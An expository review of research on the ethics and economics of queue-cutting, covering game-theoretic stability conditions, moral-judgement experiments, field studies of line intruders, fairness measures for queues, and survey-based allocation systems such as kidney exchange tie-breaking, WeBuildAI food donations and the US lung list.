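Repeated visits allow a different arrangement. Customers with urgent requests go in front of everyone without one, and customers with non-urgent requests let them. If anyone cuts with a false excuse, everybody goes back to refusing all requests for good. When both kinds of request take equally long to serve, on average, this arrangement is stable if

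δ/(1 − δ) ≥ [c_L / (c_H − c_L)] × [1 / (α(1 − α))]

c_H is how bad a minute of waiting is for someone with an urgent request, and c_L is how bad it is for someone without one. α is the share of requests that are urgent. δ, between 0 and 1, measures patience. At δ = 0.5, a benefit on the next visit is worth half as much as the same benefit today.

The condition compares the profit from one lie with the value of keeping the arrangement. Let D be the difference in waiting time between joining the end and cutting. A customer who lies about a non-urgent request saves c_L × D today. The arrangement itself doesn't change the average wait, because it only reorders the line. It moves waiting time from urgent visits to non-urgent ones, which is worth α(1 − α)(c_H − c_L) × D per visit. Since future visits count for δ/(1 − δ) times one visit today, lying doesn't pay if

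δ/(1 − δ) × α(1 − α)(c_H − c_L) × D ≥ c_L × D

and dividing out D gives the condition above.

Suppose waiting is five times as bad for an urgent request as for an ordinary one, so c_L = 1 and c_H = 5. If half the requests are urgent, the right-hand side is ¼ × 4 = 1, and customers need a δ of at least 0.5. If a tenth are urgent, the right-hand side rises to about 2.8 and the threshold for δ to about 0.74. Both values are the same if nine tenths are urgent, because a customer then gains little from priority that almost everybody else has.

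Rare exceptions are easier to universalize but harder to sustain in the game. If one request in a hundred is urgent and the costs stay the same, δ has to be at least 0.96, because each customer will seldom need the favour but a liar can gain from it on any visit. The condition matters less for excuses that others can check on the spot, such as an illness that can't be faked, because the threat of the arrangement collapsing isn't needed to deter lying.

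In another version of the model, only the person directly behind a cheat notices. That person starts refusing requests, whoever gets refused starts refusing too, and the arrangement gradually collapses. Too much patience is a problem in this version, because very patient customers would rather overlook a cheat than start the collapse of an arrangement they value. In a numerical example with ten customers, where an urgent wait costs $10 per unit of time and an ordinary one $0.20, Allon and Hanany tried 11 values of the patience parameter δ between 0.1 and 0.99, and the arrangement survived only at 0.6.

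The condition determines when a custom of letting people in could survive among selfish customers, but people in a given queue may not adopt that custom or think it right. Always refusing remains stable however patient the customers are, and so do compromises such as letting urgent cases in only when the line is short.

### Children queuing for a snack

In *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, White, Bhui and colleagues (2024) tested whether moral judgements follow this condition anyway. They reasoned that the people in a line would probably agree to an arrangement if it benefits everyone in the long run and nobody gains by abandoning it. They used stories about children queuing for a snack in a classroom. After attention checks, 48 adults remained in the first study and 200 in the second.

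Participants said whether it was OK for a child to go to the front. They also rated how bad it would be for the child to wait and how often such a situation arises, both from 1 to 7. The researchers used the first rating as c_H, set c_L to 1, and converted the second into α with

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−(frequency − 4)))

They could then calculate how far each story exceeded or fell short of the condition:

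E = δ/(1 − δ) − [c_L / (c_H − c_L)] × [1 / (α(1 − α))]

For a story with a waiting cost of 5 and a frequency of 4, α is 0.5 and E is positive if δ is above 0.5. If the frequency drops to 2, α falls to about 0.12 and δ has to exceed 0.70. The researchers couldn't observe δ, so they chose the value that fitted the judgements best.

They also recorded whether cutting would get the child a snack. Their idea was that people know what a line is for, roughly that whoever pays the cost of waiting gets the reward. A girl who already has her snack and wants a napkin doesn't interfere with that. A child who goes to the front for a snack takes the reward without paying. The first study combined both factors in one formula:

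P(OK) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁E + w₂s + β)))

where s is 1 if the child would get a snack and 0 otherwise, the weights w₁ and w₂ set the influence of each factor, and β sets the starting point. The table compares four models by BIC, on which lower is better.

| Model in the first study | Fitted numbers | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Game condition only | 2 | 0.9 |
| Snack only | 2 | −12.5 |
| Both | 3 | −21.2 |
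| Linear regression on the same variables | 4 | −16.1 |

The yes-or-no fact about the snack fits people's judgements much better by itself than the whole game-theoretic calculation does. Adding the game condition improves the fit, so waiting cost and frequency seem to carry some information that the snack doesn't. The evidence for the particular formula is weaker. The combined model beats an ordinary regression by about five BIC points, but it also has one fewer parameter, which reduces its BIC penalty.

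The formula is awkward for trivial needs because the fraction c_L/(c_H − c_L) grows without limit as c_H approaches 1. With α at 0.5, the right-hand side of the condition is 20 when the average rating for waiting cost is 1.2, and 10 when it is 1.4. Participants probably don't see a twofold difference between two stories they rate almost identically, which may be one reason why the game condition fits poorly when used alone.

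The effect of the snack resembles the distinction between people who want a line's main service and people who don't. That distinction explained little in the survey by Awad and colleagues, but the survey included medical emergencies, while the classroom stories mostly concern smaller troubles. A rule about who may take the reward might work well except in emergencies.

The second study tested whether people track more exactly what a child is owed. In one story, a boy waits his full turn and gets a bag of cookies, half of which are crushed. White and colleagues assigned him a cost of 1 and a reward of 0.5. Adding the difference between reward and cost to the formula lowered BIC from −1.4 to −16.0, so participants were more willing to let a child cut if the child had received less than the wait had earned. In each study, the main model's predictions correlated above 0.9 with the average judgements,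 but this was again measured on the stories used to fit the model.

This calculation ignores whose fault the shortfall is. In another story, a girl waits until she reaches the middle of the line, then leaves to play with toys. If half a wait counts as a cost of 0.5 and she has received nothing, her balance equals that of the boy with the crushed cookies, but many people would think she gave up her place. White and colleagues note that their model doesn't handle fault, or motives such as wanting to stand near a friend.

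They interpret the snack rule as a stored result of earlier bargaining, which saves people from imagining a negotiation every time. Their data fit that interpretation, but also a simpler one, that adults may be applying a rule their teachers taught them, with no real or imagined bargain behind it. To separate the two, an experiment would have to change what the people in line would agree to without changing the rule.

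### Bargains with a neighbour

In 2024, Levine and colleagues ran experiments on why people accept exceptions, though not in queues. In their scenario, a wealthy stranger offers a man called Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue. Hank has to accept or refuse on the spot. The rule against touching other people's property is clear, but if the offer is $1 million, the neighbour might well have agreed in return for a share.

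The first experiment divided 360 participants into six groups. In five groups, the stranger offers a different sum, from $100 to $1 million, and in the sixth, the stranger threatens to kill Hank's son. Each participant judged ten kinds of damage, from painting a mailbox to demolishing the house. Another 100 people estimated how much money an owner would demand to allow each kind. Acceptance rose with the size of the offer and fell with the amount the owner would demand, as expected if people were imagining a deal. But 59.7% of participants rejected every case they saw.

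Someone adding up gains and losses would produce the same pattern, because a bigger offer and smaller damage both raise the total. The researchers therefore asked how much of the money Hank should give his neighbour if he went ahead. Many participants said half, a common outcome of real bargaining. Others chose sums that rose with the cost of the damage, and when the offer was too small to cover it, many wanted the neighbour to get the whole offer. Concern for the neighbour's losses explains compensation but not an equal split, which a wish to maximise welfare could explain if the neighbours had similar wealth. That wish could not explain payments that rise with the damage.

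A mixture of the two motives was still possible, so the next experiment gave Hank more choices about where to send the money. He was offered $1 million to paint the house of a stranger, Steve. He had also read about Carol, whose house someone else had repainted by accident. Of 163 participants, 42% said he should take the offer and pay only Steve, and another 42% said he should refuse. About 10% wanted him to pay both, and nobody wanted him to pay only Carol. Fewer than 2% wanted him to give the money to charity, which would probably have done the most good. Participants who said Hank should accept thought he owed something to the person whose permission he would have needed.

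The last experiments changed the neighbour's character. In one version he was reasonable and would probably agree to the painting. In the other he was unreasonable, fiercely protective of his house, and likely to refuse even a deal that he thought would benefit him. More people chose to accept and share the money when the neighbour was reasonable. The difference was borderline with 145 participants (p = 0.055) but clear in a repeat with 582. This is fairly direct evidence that expected agreement matters, although a man fiercely protective of his house might also suffer more from having it painted.

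A bargain between two people, as in the case of Hank's neighbour, is much easier to imagine than one between six strangers and a cashier in a deli line. People who cut in line also rarely pay anyone. Levine and colleagues suspect that virtual bargaining works only for small groups and that universalization may serve as a shortcut for larger ones. A queue version of the last experiment would be easy to run. Researchers would use the same dropped spoon and the same delay, and tell participants either that the people waiting are happy to let others in or that they hate it.

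### Causes that the survey couldn't isolate

In the survey of 25 vignettes, respondents could have chosen their ratings to match their verdicts. The fishing experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided how many neighbours wanted the hook. The water game also avoids it, because a program calculated what would happen if everyone left, and the people giving moral judgements were never asked about this. The relationship holds under both designs, so some people's verdicts probably depend on what would happen if everyone did the same.

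The experiments also bear on Awad and colleagues' decision to remove the arrow from the cutter's welfare to the judgement. Most people let Hank damage the neighbour's property to save his son's life, but far fewer accepted the same damage for money. Saving the son brings in no money to share with the neighbour, so people probably accept the damage because of how much Hank stands to lose. The water game can't test this, because all eight characters want the same bucket of water equally. Of the queue studies here, only the classroom one measures the cutter's need, and it combines that rating with frequency in a formula. No experiment has yet varied only how badly the cutter needs to go first while keeping the request, the delay and the rarity fixed.

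It is still unclear whether people in queues think about agreement or about total welfare. For the water game, Kwon and colleagues also tried a version that counts the time people would lose if there were no line, but not anyone's gains. It fits almost as well (r = 0.886 against 0.891), so the 39 maps can't show which standard participants had in mind.

People differ in how they judge exceptions, as well as in the ratings they give. In the fishing experiment, some people considered how many others wanted the hook, but most people didn't. In Hank's case, a majority wouldn't break the rule for any of the offers they saw, whereas nobody in the water game rejected every exception to waiting in line. A single graph fitted to everyone's answers would give each person the same arrows, but different people, or different kinds of rule, may need different graphs.

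The most useful result for a machine may be that the simulation came close to people's ratings of a world without the line. A robot with a floor plan could calculate something similar without the ratings that SEP-Table needs. That would work for a blocked path to a well, but to tell the spoon case from the soda case, the robot would also need to know how many customers would come up for another drink if they felt free to, which a floor plan doesn't show.

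## What people do in real queues

The people who judged cutters in stories and video games weren't delayed if they approved and didn't have to confront a stranger if they disapproved. Researchers who send an intruder into a real line have less control over the circumstances, but they see how people act when the intruder delays them.

### Intruders without an excuse

The psychologist Stanley Milgram and his colleagues published the best-known study of this kind in 1986. His assistants cut into 129 lines at railway stations, betting shops and other places in New York. According to PsyBlog's *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?*, the intruder stepped in behind the third person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here" in a neutral tone and faced forward. The intruder left when somebody objected, or after a minute. Some lines got two intruders at once. In others, one or two more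 assistants, called "buffers", already stood directly behind the point of entry and did nothing.

*If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?* (Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues, 2014) lists how often people in each position objected.

| Intruders | Buffers | Person just ahead | First behind | Second behind | Third behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 23% | 36% | 14% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 13% | (buffer) | 17% | 0% |
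| 1 | 2 | 5% | (buffer) | (buffer) | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 22% | 87% | 43% | 9% |
| 2 | 1 | 10% | (buffer) | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | (buffer) | (buffer) | 15% |

The person directly behind the intruder objected most, and people further back rarely did. An intruder delays everyone behind by the same amount, so if people objected only because of the delay, the rates in each row would be about equal. Some people ahead of the intruder also objected, although they lost nothing. Both patterns suggest that people were partly defending a rule, and that they saw this as mainly the job of whoever stood next to the intruder.

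When there was no buffer, somebody objected in 91% of the lines with two intruders, nearly double the rate for one intruder. Location may explain part of the difference. According to summary records in Milgram's archive at Yale, 18 of these 23 two-intruder lines were at Grand Central Terminal, where people had trains to catch, while the 22 one-intruder lines were spread over eight locations.

An intruder may also annoy people by more than the minute or so of delay, because one intruder suggests that others will follow. Krawczyk and colleagues model this. If n people are ahead of you, each takes an average time t to serve, and a new intruder appears every t′ on average, your expected wait is

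n / (1/t − 1/t′)

With ten people ahead, one minute per customer and an intruder every three minutes, the wait is 15 minutes instead of 10. If intruders arrive as fast as people leave, the wait never ends. The formula describes what someone could infer from watching the line, and nobody has shown that people in queues reason this way.

### What silence means

Milgram's team recorded physical action, from a tap on the shoulder to a push, in 10% of lines. People objected aloud in 21% and with only stares or gestures in 15%. In about half of the lines, nobody did anything. In Awad and colleagues' survey, 19% to 25% of respondents accepted a cutter with no special excuse. If silence meant approval, the people in New York were about twice as tolerant of cutting as those respondents.

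Milgram had other explanations for the silence, which PsyBlog summarises. Someone who steps out to challenge an intruder may lose their own place. A fight would delay everybody, so people have a reason to tolerate an occasional intruder. People standing in single file, all facing the same way, also find it hard to act as a group. A silent line might therefore contain one person who doesn't mind, another who is afraid and a third who hasn't noticed. An observer can't tell them apart without asking them afterwards.

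The survey has the opposite weakness, because a respondent who sincerely answers "not OK" may still say nothing when someone cuts in line. A robot that learned what people accept by watching for complaints would conclude that they accept a lot of cutting, especially by customers who look likely to argue.

### A friend in the line

In 1992, Bernd Schmitt, Laurette Dubé and France Leclerc published a more tightly controlled experiment, run at the Grand Central ticket counter. They recorded how one person in line reacted when an intruder stepped in directly ahead. In half the trials, the intruder pretended to be a friend of someone already in line. The researchers also varied whether the person they were observing was last in line or had two of their assistants standing behind. They ran 30 trials of each combination.

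| Intruder | Nobody behind | Two people behind |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 37% reacted | 60% reacted |
| Apparent friend of someone in line | 10% reacted | 13% reacted |

The apparent friendship reduced reactions from 29 in 60 trials to 7 in 60. Having people behind the person being watched also seems to matter, at least when the intruder is a stranger, though the evidence is weaker because there were so few trials (a simple test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.07). The person being watched faced the same delay either way, but with two people behind, that person was also responsible for their places. In the Los Angeles Times' *Reading Between the (Long) Lines* (1992), Leclerc describes the person right behind an intruder as under a lot of pressure.

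These results also help separate the effect of location from the effect of the number of intruders in Milgram's study. At the same station, with one intruder and people waiting behind, 60% reacted, compared with 87% of those directly behind Milgram's two intruders. So the number of intruders probably mattered, and location doesn't explain the whole difference.

White and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that an adequate justification helps a cutter get in. But the justification was a personal connection, with no sign of urgency. In the survey, only 27% accepted someone joining a friend at the front of a bathroom queue, whereas 88% of the people at Grand Central let the apparent friend in without reacting. The comparison is rough because the queues and the decades differ. People at the station may have assumed that someone had been holding the friend's place, or they may have disapproved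 but not wanted to argue with two people.

A reason may not have to be good to persuade people. Krawczyk and colleagues give figures from a 1978 study in which Ellen Langer and colleagues had people ask to use a photocopier. When the requesters gave no reason, 60% of those asked agreed. When they said they were in a rush, 94% agreed. But 93% also agreed when the requesters said they had to make copies, which is true of anyone who wants a photocopier. In the survey, by contrast, acceptance depended heavily on the reason. People who have time to judge evidently distinguish between excuses that they might accept from a stranger in person.

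Schmitt and colleagues found that people tolerate delays caused by the service provider much more readily than delays caused by an intruder. When a machine serves someone out of turn, the delay has both causes, because the provider has chosen to let the intruder in. It isn't obvious which of the two ways people would react.

### Keeping places for absent people

People who queue for many hours need a rule about leaving the line. The psychologist Leon Mann studied such rules in *Queue Culture* (1969). Between 6 and 8 on an August morning in 1967, nine assistants interviewed 216 of the roughly 10,000 people waiting for tickets at the Melbourne Cricket Ground. Some people in the queue had organised shifts, in which one person could hold up to four places while the others were away. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce the study's main figures.

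| Place in the queue | Belonged to a shift system | Had seen a hostile response to pushing in | Thought place-keeping permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 (95 people) | 39% | 46% | 25% |
| 110–200 (82 people) | 23% | 33% | 35% |
| 210–330 (39 people) | 25% | 27% | 24% |

These figures show both what people did and what they thought right, in the same queue on the same morning. Near the front, 39% belonged to a shift system, but only 25% thought place-keeping was permissible. So at least 14%, or about 13 people, must have taken part in shifts without endorsing place-keeping. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have distinguished taking turns, where everybody does some of the waiting, from holding a place for somebody who does none.

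Hostility was most common near the front, which is odd if people cared only about getting tickets. Mann and a colleague, K. F. Taylor, calculated how many people could get tickets in what was apparently the same sale. With 12,500 tickets, 22 queues and a limit of four per person, the tickets could run out after about 142 people in each queue. An intruder near the front would delay the people there slightly, but could leave someone in 142nd place without tickets. However, the table counts people who had seen a hostile response, and there may have been more attempts to push in near the front.

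Helweg-Larsen and LoMonaco (2008), in *Queuing Among U2 Fans*, asked people queuing overnight for a good spot at a concert about imaginary intrusions. According to Jarrett (2008), in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*, the fans said they would be as upset by someone who cut in behind them as by someone who cut in ahead. In Milgram's lines without buffers, by contrast, 62% of those directly behind the intruders objected, but only 22% of those directly ahead did. Some of the difference may be because the fans had waited all night for their places, and because it is easier to be upset than to object.

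### Offering money for a place

If waiting costs one person more than someone ahead of them in a queue, both could gain by trading places for money. *Allocation of Waiting Time by Trading in Position on a G/M/S Queue* proves that such a market can distribute waiting time optimally, assuming that customers freely buy and sell places and know how much waiting costs each of the others.

*A Market for Time* (Oberholzer-Gee, 2003) describes a field experiment in which a stranger offered randomly chosen people in queues up to $10 for permission to cut in. Higher offers made people more likely to agree. Most people let the stranger in, but only a small minority took the money.

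So the offer of money persuaded people who didn't want to be paid. They may have treated a large offer as a sign of urgent need. Oberholzer-Gee finds that efficiency affected people's willingness, as did a sense that they shouldn't exploit a shortage. In the stories about Hank and his neighbour's house, by contrast, many participants thought that the neighbour should get half the money. But a share of $1 million is hard to compare with $10, and those participants were dividing somebody else's windfall.

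If a customer accepts payment to let a stranger in ahead, everyone further back waits longer without compensation, unless the seller leaves the line or goes to the end. Someone might therefore refuse the payment because others would also be delayed. *Jumping the queue* (Dold and Khadjavi, 2017) uses a three-player laboratory game in which two of the players can bargain over a queue jump. It tries to distinguish attachment to the procedure itself from self-interest and from dislike of unequal outcomes.

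### Order of arrival and the cost of waiting

These studies involve two standards of fairness. One is first come, first served. The other, which operations researchers call the cμ rule, serves the customer with the highest c × μ first. c is how bad a minute of waiting is for a customer, and μ is the service rate, or one divided by the average time it takes to serve that customer. If everyone takes equally long to serve, the person for whom waiting is worst goes first.

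Suppose a customer who wants a sandwich arrives just before a diabetic customer who needs juice. The sandwich takes four minutes and the juice takes one. Each minute of waiting does 1 unit of harm to the first customer and 10 to the second.

| Served first | Sandwich customer waits | Diabetic customer waits | Total waiting cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich customer | 0 minutes | 4 minutes | 40 |
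| Diabetic customer | 1 minute | 0 minutes | 1 |

Reversing the order saves 39 units, but the sandwich customer loses a minute and a place to someone who arrived later. The same comparison works for any two customers, A and B. If A goes first, B waits for the length of A's service, at a cost of c_B/μ_A. If B goes first, the cost is c_A/μ_B. Serving B first is therefore cheaper whenever

c_B × μ_B > c_A × μ_A

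The rule also favours quick requests. If waiting were equally bad for everyone, the rule would let people cut the queue for a soda as readily as for a spoon, though most survey respondents were less willing to allow it for a soda.

Some queues already have customs that resemble the cμ rule. Allon and Hanany mention people who cut in because they "just have a short question", and a paediatrician in Haifa whose door had a sign asking patients to let more urgent cases go first. A cashier can usually guess how long a request will take but has to rely on the customer's word for how bad the wait is, so such customs depend on honesty, or on customers who meet often enough to punish a lie.

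### A measure of unfairness

Queueing theorists have tried to express the conflict between seniority and short requests as a number. In 2004, David Raz, Hanoch Levy and Benjamin Avi-Itzhak proposed a measure that starts from equal shares. If N people are present at some moment, each deserves 1/N of the server's time at that moment. For customer i, who arrives at time a, leaves at time d and needs s minutes of service, the "discrimination" is

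D_i = s − ∫ₐᵈ dt/N(t)

that is, the service the customer received minus the service the customer deserved while present. A positive number means that the customer did better than an equal share. The unfairness of the whole system is the variance of D over all customers.

In the sandwich and juice example, suppose both customers arrive at almost the same time. If the sandwich goes first, both are present for 4 minutes and deserve 2 minutes each. The diabetic customer is then alone for 1 more minute and deserves all of it. The sandwich customer gets 4 minutes and deserved 2, so D is +2. The diabetic customer gets 1 and deserved 3, so D is −2. If the juice goes first, D is −0.5 for the sandwich customer and +0.5 for the diabetic customer. The variance falls from 4 to 0.25, so serving the later arrival first is much fairer by this measure.

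Seniority can reverse that result. Suppose the sandwich customer has already waited six minutes while the cashier served somebody else, and the diabetic customer arrives just as that person leaves. The sandwich customer deserved half of those six minutes and got none. Serving the two in order of arrival now leaves the sandwich customer at −1 and the diabetic customer at −2, while reversing the order leaves them at −3.5 and +0.5. The departed customer is at +3 in both cases. The variance is about 4.7 in order of arrival and 7.2 in reverse, so the sandwich customer should go first. With these service times, the two orders are equally fair if the sandwich customer has waited exactly three minutes.

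The formula does not include urgency. A customer who wanted a soda that took one minute to pour would get the same numbers as the diabetic customer. A designer who used this measure at a deli till would have to add medical need separately and decide how many minutes of someone else's waiting it justifies.

### Lines, markets and lotteries

A seller of something scarce could use a queue, raise the price until demand matches supply, or draw names at random. Shaddy and Shah (2022) studied which of these methods people think suitable. According to White and colleagues' summary, they found that people prefer markets to lines when preferences vary widely. In that case, pricing can help the good reach those who want it most. By the same reasoning, a lottery would suit a good that everybody wants about equally, because there is little difference in demand to sort people by and nobody has to queue.

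The finding is hard to reconcile with the people who turned down money for their places, since waiting was presumably a much greater burden for some of them than for others. Perhaps people accept a market that a firm announces in advance but dislike one that a stranger starts in the middle of a line. They may also view selling concert tickets differently from selling a turn.

Prices also reflect how much money people have. *The Distributional Consequences of Paid-Priority Queues* (Corvalan, 2025) compares a single free queue with a system that adds a paid fast lane. In this theoretical model, people with high incomes gain from the fast lane, while people with low incomes stay in the free line and are worse off. People with middle incomes pay for the fast lane once it exists, even though they would be at least as happy with the single free queue. If an airport treated fast-lane sales as evidence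 of support for the system, it would count these passengers as supporters.

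## Allocation systems built from people's fairness judgements

Some researchers have used survey answers to set priorities for scarce goods, such as donated kidneys. The designers of an allocation system choose in advance which facts will count in every future case, whereas a deli cashier hears a customer's excuse and decides on the spot.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give them one but isn't compatible. In a kidney exchange, these pairs trade donors. A computer program looks for the set of trades that helps the most patients. Several sets can tie, and the program then picks one arbitrarily. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used survey answers to break these ties.

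They first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which facts about a patient a kidney policy should consider. Age came up 80 times, although the instructions had given it as an example. Habits that affect health came up 53 times and general health 44 times. Having dependants came fourth, with only 18 mentions, so the researchers kept the top three.

A second group of 289 workers then chose which of two patients should get a single kidney. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These options make eight profiles and 28 pairs. Each respondent judged every pair once, so the answers can't show whether respondents would make the same choices again.

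The researchers turned the 8,092 choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each profile i a positive score p. The probability that a respondent prefers profile i to profile j is

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | How often chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | In remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | No | 63% | 0.103 |
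| 70 | Rare | No | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | In remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | In remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Heavy | No | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | In remission | 6% | 0.003 |

For example, the model predicts that 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103), or about 70%, of respondents would choose a 30-year-old who drinks rarely and has had cancer over one who drinks heavily and has not had cancer.

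Freedman and colleagues also fitted a simpler model with one weight per feature, so each disadvantage multiplies the score by a fixed amount. The published table seems to list this model's results in the wrong rows. It gives 0.089 for a 30-year-old with cancer and heavy drinking, but multiplying its scores for each problem alone gives 0.29 × 0.13, or about 0.038. Putting the values in descending order beside the profiles above removes the contradiction. The mistake doesn't affect the simulations, which used the scores in the table here.

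The top score is more than four times the second, which means that about 81% of people would prefer the first patient, not that saving that patient is worth as much as saving four others. The program therefore first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then searches for the set of that size with the highest total score.

The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. The rate was about the same for every profile without the scores, but with them, pairs whose patient had the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. A rule that only breaks ties can therefore have a large effect over time. Almost all of this effect fell on pairs in which the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, which have the fewest possible matches, so the patients who lost most were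 already hard to match.

The exact scores had little effect on the results. When the researchers replaced them with values falling evenly from 1 to 0.993 in the same order, the program matched almost the same proportions of each profile. The two sets of scores can lead to different choices. Saving the best- and worst-ranked patients scores higher than saving two second-ranked ones under the original scores (1.003 against 0.472), but lower under the evenly spaced ones (1.993 against 1.998). Such choices must have been rare or unimportant in the simulations.

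The system ran only in simulation, and Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights on real patients. A real exchange would need to distinguish more than two ages, take medical advice on matters such as cancer in remission, and include the views of patients, donors and surgeons.

### Voting on food donations

412 Food Rescue, a charity based in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from donors such as grocery shops and sends it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Employees called dispatchers decide who gets each donation, and volunteers deliver it. In the late 2010s, each dispatcher handled over 100 donations on a busy day, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with the charity on an algorithm to recommend recipients.

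The 23 participants were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The people who eat the food didn't take part, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The questions described each organisation by its travel time from the donor, its number of clients, the income, poverty and food access in their neighbourhood, and its recent donations. Some participants also took the type of food into account.

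From these answers, a program fitted a separate model for each participant. If x₁ to x_n are the facts about an organisation and β₁ to β_n are the participant's weights, the organisation's score is

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_nx_n

Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Fifteen people compared their handwritten model with the one fitted to their answers, and ten chose the fitted one. Among the 14 whose results Lee and colleagues list, the fitted models matched an average of 83% of new answers and the handwritten ones 78%. One participant chose his handwritten model, which matched 76%, over a fitted one that matched 90%, because he thought policy should come from principles. An employee found that her fitted model emphasised travel time, while her handwritten one favoured poorer areas.

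When a donation arrives, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations. The Borda rule then combines the rankings. If there are m organisations, each ranking gives m − k points to the one in position k, and the organisation with the highest total wins.

All but one of the participants who discussed the voting thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they gave 46% of the vote to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Since only three employees took part, each employee's model had about as much influence as five models from recipient organisations. The dispatcher sees the top 12 organisations and makes the final choice.

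Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from March to August 2018.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Voting models |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
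| Median delivery distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing at random gave a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm closed most of the gap between the dispatchers' pattern and an even spread. It also favoured poorer areas and shortened the typical trip. But the dispatchers dealt with real organisations, which can turn food down, while the simulation checked only opening hours and food type.

It is also unclear how much the voting contributed. Two of the facts the models use are how recently and how often an organisation has received food. Any program that used them might have spread donations more evenly than dispatchers relying on memory. To isolate the effect of voting, the researchers could have compared the voting system with a single model written by the staff.

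By 2019 the researchers had built the tool into the charity's software and tried it out with participants, but they were still planning a field deployment. According to an undated project page, University of Texas at Austin's *Current Projects*, the team is exploring ways to scale the approach. In May 2025 the charity launched a tool for a different job, *RescueLens* (2025), which uses a language model to sort volunteers' feedback. A separate platform, described in *Automating Food Drop* (2024), has matched rejected truckloads of food with food banks since April 2024. Its designers chose the matching algorithm using mathematical results and experiments.

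### Combining people who disagree

A designer can combine people's judgements in at least three ways. The first is to build a pooled majority table, which records the option most people prefer in each pair. The second is to average people's weights for each feature, which gives one set of weights for the whole group. The third, used in WeBuildAI, is to keep a separate model for each person and combine the models' outputs by vote.

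In an invented example, a cashier can serve one of three customers next. One feels faint and wants a cooked meal, one needs milk warmed for a baby, and one needs water to take a painkiller. On a scale from 0 to 100, their needs score 90, 85 and 75, and the speed of serving them scores 20, 50 and 85. Each of seven people has a model that multiplies need and speed by that person's weights and adds the results.

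| People | Weight on need | Weight on speed | Meal | Milk | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 83 | 81.5 | 76 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27 | 53.5 | 84 |

In the majority table, the meal beats the milk by four votes to three and the water by the same margin, so the cashier serves the meal first. The average weight on need is about 0.76. With that weight, the meal scores 73.0, the milk 76.5 and the water 77.4, so the water goes first. Under the Borda rule, the meal gets 8 points, the milk 9 and the water 4, so the milk goes first.

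The majority table does not reflect how close the four people in the first row came to choosing the milk. Averaging accounts for this, but it lets the one person with unusual weights decide the result. The Borda rule favours the milk because nobody ranks it last, but the outcome then depends on who else is waiting. If the customer who wants water leaves, the meal beats the milk by 4 points to 3, even though the water would not have won. Similarly, at 412 Food Rescue, an organisation that closes early could change which of two others gets a donation.

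When everyone judges every pair of kidney patient profiles, sorting the profiles by Bradley–Terry score gives the same order as sorting them by how often people chose them. If each person's answers are consistent, a Borda vote also gives this order. Since the order was almost all that mattered in the simulations, a Borda vote would probably have matched nearly the same patients.

George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, look for common ground instead of a winner. A middle ground, in their definition, is a set of statements that meets five conditions:

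1. The statements are consistent with each other and rule something out.
2. If everyone's original statements are compatible, the middle ground is equivalent to all of them together.
3. Each statement in it is compatible with every single statement that anyone made.
4. Each follows from what at least one person said.
5. No stronger set meets the other four conditions.

In their example, a car can spare only one of two groups. One person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs. Another would do the opposite. George and Ozaki suggest the statement that the first group is at least as good as two adults and three children without the dogs. In their system, removing dogs never makes a group more worth saving, so the statement follows from the first person's view. The second person can accept it too, since the dogs may have been the reason for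 their choice.

They prove that some disagreements have no middle ground and others have more than one. Even when a middle ground exists, it may not settle the decision, and here it doesn't determine which of the two original groups to save. It could still help a committee separate what people dispute from what they could all accept, before anyone chooses a voting rule.

### A survey behind the US lung list

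One system in routine use drew on a similar survey. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for transplant waiting lists in the United States. When it redesigned the lung list, it asked patients, doctors and others to compare pairs of goals on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the answers of 196 people, who took eight minutes on average.

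The new system scores each patient by a weighted sum of ratings between 0 and 1. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, simulated six sets of weights before the system came into force.

| Goal | Weight from the survey | Weights in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Access for patients under 18 | 22% | 20% |
| Survival after the transplant | 19% | 13–25% |
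| Medical urgency | 18% | 20–33% |
| Biology that makes matching harder | 18% | 15% |
| Access for past living donors | 11% | 5% |
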